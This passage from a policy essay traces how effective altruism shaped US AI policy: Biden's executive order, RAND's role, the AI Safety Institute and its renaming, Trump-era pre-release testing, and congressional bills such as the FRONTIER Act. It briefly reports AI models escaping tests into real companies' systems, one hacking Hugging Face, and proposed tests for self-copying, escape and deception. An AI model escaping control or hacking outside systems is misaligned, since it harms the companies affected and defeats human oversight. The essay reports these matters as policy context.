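A year later the White House (2024) announced that agencies had finished all of the more than one hundred tasks due by then. The order's provisions differed in legal force, however. The catastrophic-risk camp got only a small part of the order, the reporting duty, but that was the part that bound AI developers directly. Most of the civil-rights and labor provisions produced reports and guidance, or "encouraged" independent regulators to use powers they already had, and the firmest of them applied only to the government.

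### RAND's part in the order

Matheny headed the RAND Corporation by then. According to the Washington Examiner, he said at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an important executive action that he expected from the White House the following week. Given the date, he probably meant that month's update to the controls, not the original 2022 rules. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* records a $10.5 million gift the same month, for Matheny to spend at his discretion.

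There is also public evidence in the Senate testimony of Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked on technology at the White House and the National Security Council. He testified to a subcommittee on September 19, six weeks before Biden signed the order. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, made six recommendations and suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations, which he described as several times larger than any previous AI system.

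A year later Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), sent Matheny a hostile letter about all this. He cited *Politico*'s reporting that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section containing the reporting duty. RAND's spokesperson had described its role as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also wrote that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. That is roughly true of the subjects, but much less true of the substance:

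| What Alstott recommended | What Biden ordered |
|---|---|
| Owners of large clusters report them, secure them and check who is using them for very large computations | Owners report clusters; Commerce drafts rules for identifying foreign customers |
| Developers of models above 10^26 operations must keep them secure | Developers report what security they have |
| Independent assessors check these models before, during and after training, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report their own test results; nobody can hold a model back |
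| Companies get legal protection for sharing safety problems | No general protection |
| Gene-synthesis companies must know their customers | A screening framework, binding mainly on federally funded research |
| Companies must screen longer pieces of synthetic genetic material for pathogens | The same framework |

Alstott's third recommendation would have given the government something like a licensing power, which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. The White House left it out of the order. Alstott's example of a computing cluster, 10,000 advanced chips, was also about a tenth of the size the order's threshold implied.

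Cruz's better point was about conflicts of interest. Matheny was one of the trustees who help choose Anthropic's board while RAND was advising the White House on rules for companies like Anthropic. He had stepped down by the time Cruz wrote, though Cruz listed him as a current trustee. Cruz was also wrong to call Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies, and most of his letter was about social-media censorship, which has no obvious connection to Alstott's recommendations.

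RAND's influence on the reporting requirement is the best-documented case of someone close to effective altruism shaping a federal rule. The evidence is Matheny's remark, the reported drafts and the matching number. Alstott may have gotten the number from former colleagues at the White House rather than giving it to them, but even then the idea was circulating in a small group of people who knew one another.

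Even without RAND, Biden would very likely have issued an order in the fall of 2023, though perhaps with a vaguer reporting duty. After ChatGPT, every politician needed a position on AI. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test new models before release and share information about risks with the government. The order's reporting duty made part of that promise mandatory. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had also watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, in which the villain is a rogue AI, and found plenty more to worry about. Unions and civil-rights groups were asking for action too, and RAND had little influence on the sections of the order that dealt with their concerns.

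### The AI Safety Institute

The order gave much of the testing work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specializes in measurement. Two days after Biden signed it, Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute, which the department housed at NIST. Britain had announced its own institute the week before. The American institute had very little money, with Congress providing up to $10 million for it in March 2024.

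The first complaint came from Congress in mid-December 2023, when leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST about research grants it planned to make through the institute. According to VentureBeat, they were mainly concerned about a potential grant to RAND, and they criticized the agency for its lack of transparency and for not announcing a competition for the money. They also warned that AI safety researchers often cite one another without the outside criticism that improves scientific work.

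This was a serious objection from people who generally wanted NIST to succeed. If RAND had helped write an order that created work for NIST, and NIST had then paid RAND for some of that work without a competition, the arrangement would have looked bad even if RAND was the best candidate. The letter is evidence of a plan that worried Congress, not of a grant to RAND.

The next dispute was over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. He had helped develop the standard technique for training chatbots on human feedback while at OpenAI, and had started the testing project that became METR. He was also close to effective altruism, had once advised Open Philanthropy, and in 2023 had put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20%. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over the appointment because they feared his ties to effective altruism and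 longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity. One source said he had been rushed through the hiring process. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, reportedly ordered the hiring.

The story relied on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation", and it is unclear whether they worked at NIST. Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety that April. Ars Technica looked for public statements from NIST staff who might be considering leaving and found none, though the department doesn't comment on staffing. Some employees may well have been angry, but reporters said only that staff had "threatened to resign", and nobody has shown that anyone left because of Christiano.

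Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank on science and security, partly defended both sides. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" to test whether models could help people make weapons, a task the order had specifically given NIST. But he understood why people trained in careful measurement were uneasy about evaluating "hypothetical risks", and he hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if the agency's best scientists left because of it.

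Christiano's appointment is a clear example of the movement's reach, because he and his colleagues decided what the institute's tests would look for. It is less clear how different another appointee would have been. The movement had paid for much of the small field of testing models for dangerous abilities, so a commerce secretary who wanted an expert quickly would mostly have found people with some connection to it. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their new models before release. Both companies had promised outside testing the year before, so the institute didn't have to persuade them to accept it.

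### What Trump repealed and what he kept

Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, and Trump did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The repeal ended the reporting duty and stopped the proposed quarterly rule. Reports and guidance that agencies had already produced were not automatically withdrawn, but the president no longer instructed officials to follow them.

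Parts of Biden's AI order survived its repeal in some form. In April 2025 Trump's budget office replaced Biden's rules for the government's own AI but kept minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses. A month later Trump told officials to revise or replace the gene-synthesis framework and make it easier to enforce. California included the order's 10^26 threshold in its 2025 law on frontier models.

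The AI Safety Institute nearly closed. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon after the inauguration and later joined Anthropic. In February, Fortune (2025) reported that planned layoffs of recently hired federal workers could force the institute to close, because most of its staff were still on probation. But the institute had supporters who were neither effective altruists nor Democrats. In May, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House China Committee (2025) urged the Commerce Department to expand the institute's role, because they wanted someone to track China's progress in AI.

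In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*), though the standards had always been voluntary. The center kept testing models, with more emphasis on national security and foreign competitors. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

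The administration also remained wary of people from AI safety circles. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them about Burns.

In May 2025, the Trump administration rescinded a chip export rule that Biden's officials had issued in their last week. The rule would have limited chip sales to most countries and required licenses to export the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The controls on China from 2022 and 2023 stayed, though the Washington Examiner's statement that the administration "rescinded the rule restricting chip exports" could suggest otherwise. Trump has since loosened the China controls.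 In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The H200 is a better chip than the A100s and H100s that Biden had blocked. China still can't buy Nvidia's best chips without a license.

### Testing returns

In the spring of 2026 the administration began to rebuild much of what it had repealed. The immediate cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company initially gave access to only about 40 organizations. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. Musk's companies had declined to work with the institute under Biden. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said that companies should release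 models only after someone had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug".

On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Agencies use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count. This avoids the problem with Biden's computation threshold, which goes out of date, but outsiders can't check where the line is. The order doesn't cover biological weapons or loss of control. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out a licensing requirement.

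About a week later, Commerce Secretary Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company took down its Mythos and Fable models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described this as "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could later extend to other companies. Biden's order did not give the commerce secretary comparable power over a model.

The rules have been hard to study since then. In August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that officials had settled how the voluntary testing would work, but in September its *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that they hadn't published the framework. It was still secret in October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called it a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders didn't know which models it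 covered or whether companies could share them with foreign governments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to take AI safety on "institutional faith".

These events are probably the best available test of how much federal policy needed effective altruism. The administration disliked the movement and repealed the order that the movement had helped write, but within 17 months it turned to testing models before release because of what one model could do to computer networks. That suggests some form of testing would have come anyway once models became dangerous enough. The movement's allies may have brought it forward by two or three years, and officials in 2026 could use a center and testing methods that already existed. They kept few of the order's provisions for public reporting and none of its sections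 on workers.

In November 2026 the center had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, although the center is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. It has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and has stopped publishing its research.

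## What did the movement change in Congress?

The testing that Trump's officials rebuilt in 2026 rests on executive orders and voluntary agreements, which a president can end in a day. Congress could make the testing permanent, but by early December 2026 it had not passed a law regulating frontier models.

The catastrophic-risk camp could still have influenced Congress by putting its subject on the agenda, by supplying text for bills, or by winning votes. The evidence is strong for the agenda, fairly good for the text and weak for the votes.

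### Altman asks for a license

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of ability. The agency would set safety standards and take licenses away from companies that broke them. One of the tests he suggested was whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers.

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, read out Altman's 2015 remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then guessed that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and Altman answered the question about jobs.

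In July Blumenthal's subcommittee heard testimony from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, who warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. None of the three was a spokesman for effective altruism, although Open Philanthropy had been a major funder of Russell's research center since 2016.

In September Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a one-page plan for an AI law. An independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as face recognition, a concern of the present-harms camp. People could sue AI companies for harm, and the companies could not invoke Section 230, the law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post.

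Altman later changed his mind about licensing. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous".

### Schumer's closed forums

Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, wanted senators to learn about AI before they wrote bills. Between September and December 2023 he held nine "AI Insight Forums", closed to the public, with more than 150 guests in all. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Altman attended the first, along with union and civil-rights leaders and two well-known researchers on AI's present harms, Deborah Raji and Rumman Chowdhury. Hawley stayed away, complaining that the Senate was asking monopolists for advice behind closed doors.

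Only one of the nine forums was mainly about catastrophe. Its title included "guarding against doomsday scenarios", and its guests included Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Schumer also invited people who disagreed with them, such as the computer scientist Andrew Ng and Janet Haven, who directed Data & Society, a research institute concerned with technology's present effects.

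Five forums dealt mostly with present or familiar problems: jobs, uses of AI in areas such as health and housing, elections, privacy and liability, and copyright and transparency. There were also an opening session and forums on innovation and national security. Catastrophic risk therefore didn't displace other subjects, at least by number of sessions. It was more prominent in the press, where Musk's warning about a risk to civilization drew much of the attention after the first forum.

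The forums led to a May 2024 "roadmap" by Schumer and Senators Rounds, Heinrich and Young. It recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research and development. It mentioned testing models for dangerous abilities but left the details, like nearly everything else, to Senate committees. Civil-rights and consumer groups thought it offered them far too little, and the catastrophic-risk camp did not get much either.

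### Four ways to regulate a model

Congress has considered four main tools for problems such as a company training an AI model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. These tools would take effect at different times.

**Licensing** would stop the company from releasing the model, or perhaps from training it, until a regulator approved. It is the only one of the four that necessarily requires a government decision beforehand. People who think we might not recover from the first serious failure like it best. The present-harms camp has been more interested in requiring approval for particular uses, such as hiring or policing, than for large models. Critics in both parties worry that big companies could afford a license and small ones couldn't.

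Mandatory testing would force a company to look for problems in its model. It wouldn't necessarily stop the model's release, because a law can require a test without setting a consequence for failing. Both camps favor testing, but one wants to check models for help with weapons and signs of deception, while the other wants to check for biased decisions about loans or jobs.

It also matters who does the testing. If companies choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have a reason to be lenient. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) predicts a race to the bottom unless the government licenses auditors and sets minimum standards. He is a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group with roots in effective altruism.

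Under **incident reporting**, the government would learn when a model's parameters were stolen or a model did something dangerous. It is cheap and faces the least opposition, but the virus-making model might not cause a reportable incident until someone used it. Whom the law helps also depends on how it defines an incident. A rule covering only escapes and weapons wouldn't record cases where a faulty algorithm wrongly denied someone benefits.

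Liability would let victims sue after an AI system harms them, and the threat of lawsuits might make companies more careful. Consumer advocates and trial lawyers like it because it helps people who have already been hurt. In September 2025 Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, proposed treating AI systems like other products under liability law. Some people worried about catastrophe favor it too, but it works badly for the largest disasters, because no company could pay for a pandemic that killed millions and no lawsuit could follow human extinction.

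### Why little passed by the end of 2024

Many of the obstacles to an AI law in Congress had nothing to do with effective altruism. House Republicans removed their own speaker in October 2023 and took three weeks to replace him, and Congress then went into an election year. Biden's executive order on AI also made a law seem less urgent. Republican leaders in the House didn't want new agencies or licenses, which ruled out the Hawley–Blumenthal plan.

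Even modest bills failed. The movement and the industry both wanted a law giving the AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis, but Congress didn't pass one. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to do this in July 2024. That October, more than 60 companies and other organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, asked Congress to pass such a law before the year ended. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which an effective altruist had founded, organized the appeal with a technology trade association.

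Some members had heard the argument about catastrophe and weren't convinced. JD Vance, then a senator, said at a hearing in July 2024 that he suspected large AI companies of talking up the dangers to get rules that would protect them from competitors. That August, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, opposed a California bill on frontier models. She thought it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrated risks such as discrimination, misinformation and sexual deepfakes.

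Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, led a House task force on AI with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Obernolte liked to say that the real dangers of AI weren't evil robots with red laser eyes. The task force's December 2024 report recommended regulating AI a little at a time, mostly through the agencies that already oversaw each industry.

### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws to their large budget bill, which passed by one vote. Obernolte supported the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was in the bill and would have voted no. She argued that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, so taking away states' power to respond was dangerous.

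Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban so that states would have to accept it to get certain federal broadband money. Forty attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected, along with unions, children's advocates and musicians.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* shows how varied the opponents' arguments were. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that states would have to choose between protecting residents and getting broadband. Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" because AI could change the world fundamentally within two years.

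Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, probably mattered most at the end. She wanted states to be able to protect children online and musicians from AI copies of their voices. She first agreed with Cruz on a five-year ban with exceptions, then decided the exceptions were too weak and proposed removing the ban. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

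The vote makes opposition to the ban look more united than it was. After the compromise collapsed, the ban's supporters gained nothing by voting to keep it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

ARI and other groups worried about catastrophe lobbied against the ban, so they can claim some credit for its defeat. But Blackburn gave different reasons for opposing it, and the governors were defending their states' powers. The coalition would probably have been strong enough to defeat the ban without effective altruists.

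### Hawley and Blumenthal try again

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a tougher bill in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to submit them to a testing program at the Energy Department. A company that released a model without complying could have faced fines of at least $1 million a day. Officials would have tested whether models could escape human control or be used as weapons. The program would also have developed options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalization.

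The Biden order had only asked companies to report their own tests, so this was much closer to what the catastrophic-risk camp wanted. But Hawley also had his own reasons, since he had fought large technology companies for years and talked about AI as a threat to workers, children and ordinary people's control over their lives.

The bill didn't pass, but part of it reappeared in a framework that Senate Republicans released in March 2026, which would preempt, or override, many state laws. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes an "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program" in the framework that would also be at the Energy Department and study loss of control. Republicans could now offer an idea from the catastrophic-risk camp in return for preemption.

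Republican leaders had tried and failed to get preemption into the annual defense bill in late 2025. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes John Thune, the Senate majority leader, as saying both sides were "kind of dug in". It also reports that ARI opposed preemption with money from donors aligned with effective altruism. Whistleblower groups opposed it for their own reasons. Their joint letter, published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), pointed out that California protects employees who report catastrophic risks even when their company has broken no law. Preemption would have ended that protection.

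Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that December. An order can direct federal lawyers to challenge those laws, but it can't repeal them.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan (2026) released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. According to Bullock, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner for a bill that preempted state laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and wrote that she did so because of Anthropic's Mythos model.

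The draft offered federal audits and transparency rules in exchange for three years of preemption. Hardly anyone liked the whole bargain, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition from industry, civil society and labor. ArcaMax reported that Brad Carson, ARI's president, called preemption a "generational mistake".

Much of the argument was about a phrase in the draft, which would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, plus a California law on disclosing training data. Bullock thought it would be reasonable to trade weaker state safety laws for a stronger federal one. But he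 doubted that courts would read the phrase as narrowly as Trahan's office did, and thought the draft as written was worse than nothing.

Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors in total. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, sets out its main provisions:

- It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same number as in Biden's order, but officials could change the threshold as technology develops.
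- Large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. The plan has to cover how they assess risks, protect model parameters from theft and decide whether to release a model.
- They must report safety incidents to the federal government, and state attorneys general can ask to receive the reports.
- The very largest developers must also hire independent auditors, whom a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license.

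These provisions rely mostly on disclosure and audits. Companies wouldn't need a license to train or release a model, although the bill gives officials some emergency powers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte as saying it would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk". This was a considerable shift for Obernolte, who used to warn against worrying about robots with laser eyes, though he still wanted to spare companies a patchwork of state rules.

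Groups from the catastrophic-risk camp were much more positive about the bill. In *What They're Saying*, a release from Trahan's office, Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, described it as "a step in the right direction" but said some important issues remained. The release also quotes the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, which liked that the bill left smaller companies alone.

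### Letters in September

Members of Congress started writing letters after models broke out of tests and into real companies' systems over the summer. House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August to ask how the companies had monitored their models and what had changed since the incidents, according to Stanciuc.

On September 16, ten representatives released a letter asking House leaders to hold quick votes on bills about oversight, security and transparency, though they didn't insist on any one bill. The signers were three Republicans (Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick) and seven Democrats, including Trahan, Lieu and Don Beyer of Virginia. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Trahan's office, quotes them describing the incidents as "warning shots before true catastrophes occur".

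The letter had little immediate effect. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) notes that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its model had hacked Hugging Face, which the representatives took as proof that companies' own testing wasn't enough. The article reports that Speaker Mike Johnson sent the House home a day early for a recess lasting through the midterm elections. Two days before the letter came out, Trump called fears about AI a "hoax".

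Twenty organizations wrote to the Senate the same day. Their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, called the risks from advanced AI "catastrophic and plausibly existential" and asked for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and the Future of Life Institute were expected signers, but Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed. In 2023 such groups mostly did not talk about extinction.

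Meanwhile, Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a Senate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes Reuters reporting that the bill would legally require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block some models, companies could appeal to a federal court, and the bill would override state laws. The senators hadn't published any text. Cruz's involvement is striking because two years earlier he had attacked RAND for helping the White House write rules on the same subject. He said his concern was biological and nuclear threats.

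### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16, *Politico* published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company had told Congress in June not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Safety groups didn't think the draft met that standard.

Anthropic's leaked AI bill would let the government block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (2026), the danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

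Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that the court would not be told to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He also thought the draft would stop state courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk, which could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

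Oversight of evaluators was another problem. The FRONTIER Act would have the government license them, while Anthropic's draft would have them register and vouch for themselves. Bullock expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Nat Purser, of an institute that works on AI auditing, objected that Commerce could never update the standards, even though the draft overrode state laws that might have filled the gap.

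The critics have the stronger argument on blocking and auditing. Anthropic had some reason to want a court involved, since the Commerce Department had forced it to take down its best models in June without a hearing. But a bill can require a hearing without making the government's case so hard to prove. Hashim also credits the draft with better rules than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research.

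Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. People often describe several of the groups that forced this retreat as part of the same movement as Anthropic.

### Members who didn't need effective altruism

Several members came to similar worries in other ways. Lieu, who has a computer science degree, wrote in January 2023 that AI "freaks me out", and that spring he proposed a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. He still wants developers to include a way to shut down their models, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, said in 2023 that he was more terrified than hopeful about AI. He later proposed federal oversight aimed at biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont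 independent, first became concerned about AI because of billionaires and jobs, and by 2025 he was also warning that humans could lose control of it.

Greg Casar, a progressive Democrat from Texas, is a more recent case. In October 2026 he and 19 colleagues wrote to Altman after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, whom they called "apparent whistleblowers". *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the three had exchanged disappearing messages with a researcher then at Redwood Research, one of Coefficient's largest grantees. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking rules on sensitive information, and they denied sharing anything confidential outside the company. Casar may not care about effective altruism, but he sided with people from its circles against an AI company.

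These members could have read things that the movement paid for, and some had fellows with outside funding in their offices. Such influence is hard to rule out, but the timing suggests that events did more. ChatGPT came before the burst of activity in 2023, and Trahan named Mythos as her reason for acting in 2026. The camp contributed by having an explanation, witnesses and proposals ready when members went looking for them.

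### Whose text, whose votes?

The best evidence that the camp supplied bill text comes from California, where a bill's official sponsors help draft and promote it. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047, the state bill that Lofgren opposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, returned in 2025 with SB 53, a milder bill sponsored by Encode and the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

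Bullock found that some of the transparency provisions in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft were "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53. The requirement to publish a safety plan came from an idea that METR and Anthropic developed in 2023 and other companies copied voluntarily. A practice from a small circle of safety researchers thus became state law and then the core of the main federal bill, though other people shaped it along the way, including an expert panel that Newsom appointed after his veto.

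The changes made in the seven weeks between the June draft and the FRONTIER Act look like another success. Trahan's office says it used the time to collect feedback, narrow the preemption and sharpen the auditing rules, which is roughly what Bullock had asked for. Unions and consumer groups had also complained about preemption, so the narrowing can't be credited to him alone. Specialists are more likely to be behind the auditing changes, since few other people had detailed opinions about how to license an AI auditor.

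Neither chamber has held a floor vote on a bill to regulate frontier models, so nobody can show that the movement won one. Bills that address present harms have advanced further. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Only two House members voted against it. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill to let victims of such fakes sue, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Parents and victims can describe what happened to them, and members of Congress don't need to accept a forecast to vote for these bills. The AI-risk groups now have money to spend on elections, which may change members' calculations, but it hasn't yet led to a law.

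### Preemption after the midterms

On November 19, Beyer, Sara Jacobs (D-California) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) published the outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety plans and incident reports, impose fines for violations, and create an emergency power to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would let states pass stronger laws. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office. Maloy wanted to leave room for Utah's own safeguards, a common Republican position on states' rights.

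State frontier laws therefore remain in force, and Congress has several incompatible plans for them. The FRONTIER Act would replace a few with federal rules, the Senate negotiators would override more, and the SAFE AI Act would keep them all. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Athena Smith (2026) thinks the Democrats' gains in November could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but doesn't expect them to end the patchwork of state laws.

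## Why do researchers of present-day AI harms object to talk of extinction?

Most researchers of AI's present harms don't think they have won the argument over priorities, even though Congress has passed a law on sexual deepfakes and none on frontier models. Since the spring of 2023 they have objected that people who warn of extinction have weak evidence, draw attention away from the companies responsible for AI, care more about future people than about those suffering now, and use up attention and money.

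### Systems already in use

The present-harms camp mostly studies particular systems that companies and governments have already deployed. In 2019, for example, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted how much patients would cost rather than how sick they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the software scored them as healthier than equally sick white patients. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients picked for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

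Other systems don't work. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used software to accuse about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and a state review later found that 93% of the accusations it checked were wrong. Findings like these don't depend on a forecast, and the researchers can point to the victims and to the agency that bought the software.

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017, after the Obama White House organized a symposium on AI's near-term effects. Whittaker and the institute's current directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, advised Lina Khan when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, so researchers of present-day harms had their own access to Washington policymakers. The institute now works as much on corporate power as on bias. In June 2026 its staff testified to the Senate Banking Committee and to a House subcommittee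 on protections for workers, according to the AI Now Institute. In October it co-hosted a "People's AI Assembly" in New York, where Mayor Zohran Mamdani talked about limiting data centers.

Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) a year after she left Google in a dispute over a paper. Google said she had resigned, but she says it fired her. The paper, *Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), warned that large language models pick up prejudices from text that nobody has checked, and that readers mistake their fluent writing for understanding. According to *Time*, DAIR mainly studies the poorly paid workers, many in poorer countries, on whom AI companies depend, and the beliefs of people who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.

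The camp's most visible success in Washington was the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The sociologist Alondra Nelson led the work on it at the White House science office. The Blueprint had no legal force. Its first principle, "safe and effective systems", called for testing before deployment, continued monitoring and independent evaluation. The catastrophic-risk camp asks for much the same for frontier models, but wants testers to look for different dangers.

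### Weak evidence

Days after the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its letter asking for a pause, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the risks the letter described were hypothetical. They complained that it addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media.

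Some of this skepticism was about whether AI works at all. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites a 2022 argument by Deborah Raji and colleagues that people who fear losing control of AI assume a competence that deployed systems often lack. Michigan's fraud detector, for example, was dangerous because it was bad at detecting fraud.

The objection that AI isn't capable has become harder to defend, since the models that broke into real companies' systems in 2026 were alarmingly capable. A better version accepts that AI is capable and disputes the steps from there to extinction. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) disputes both *AI 2027* and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He says both rely on the same sequence of events, in which AI improves itself explosively, becomes superintelligent and turns out to have lethal goals.

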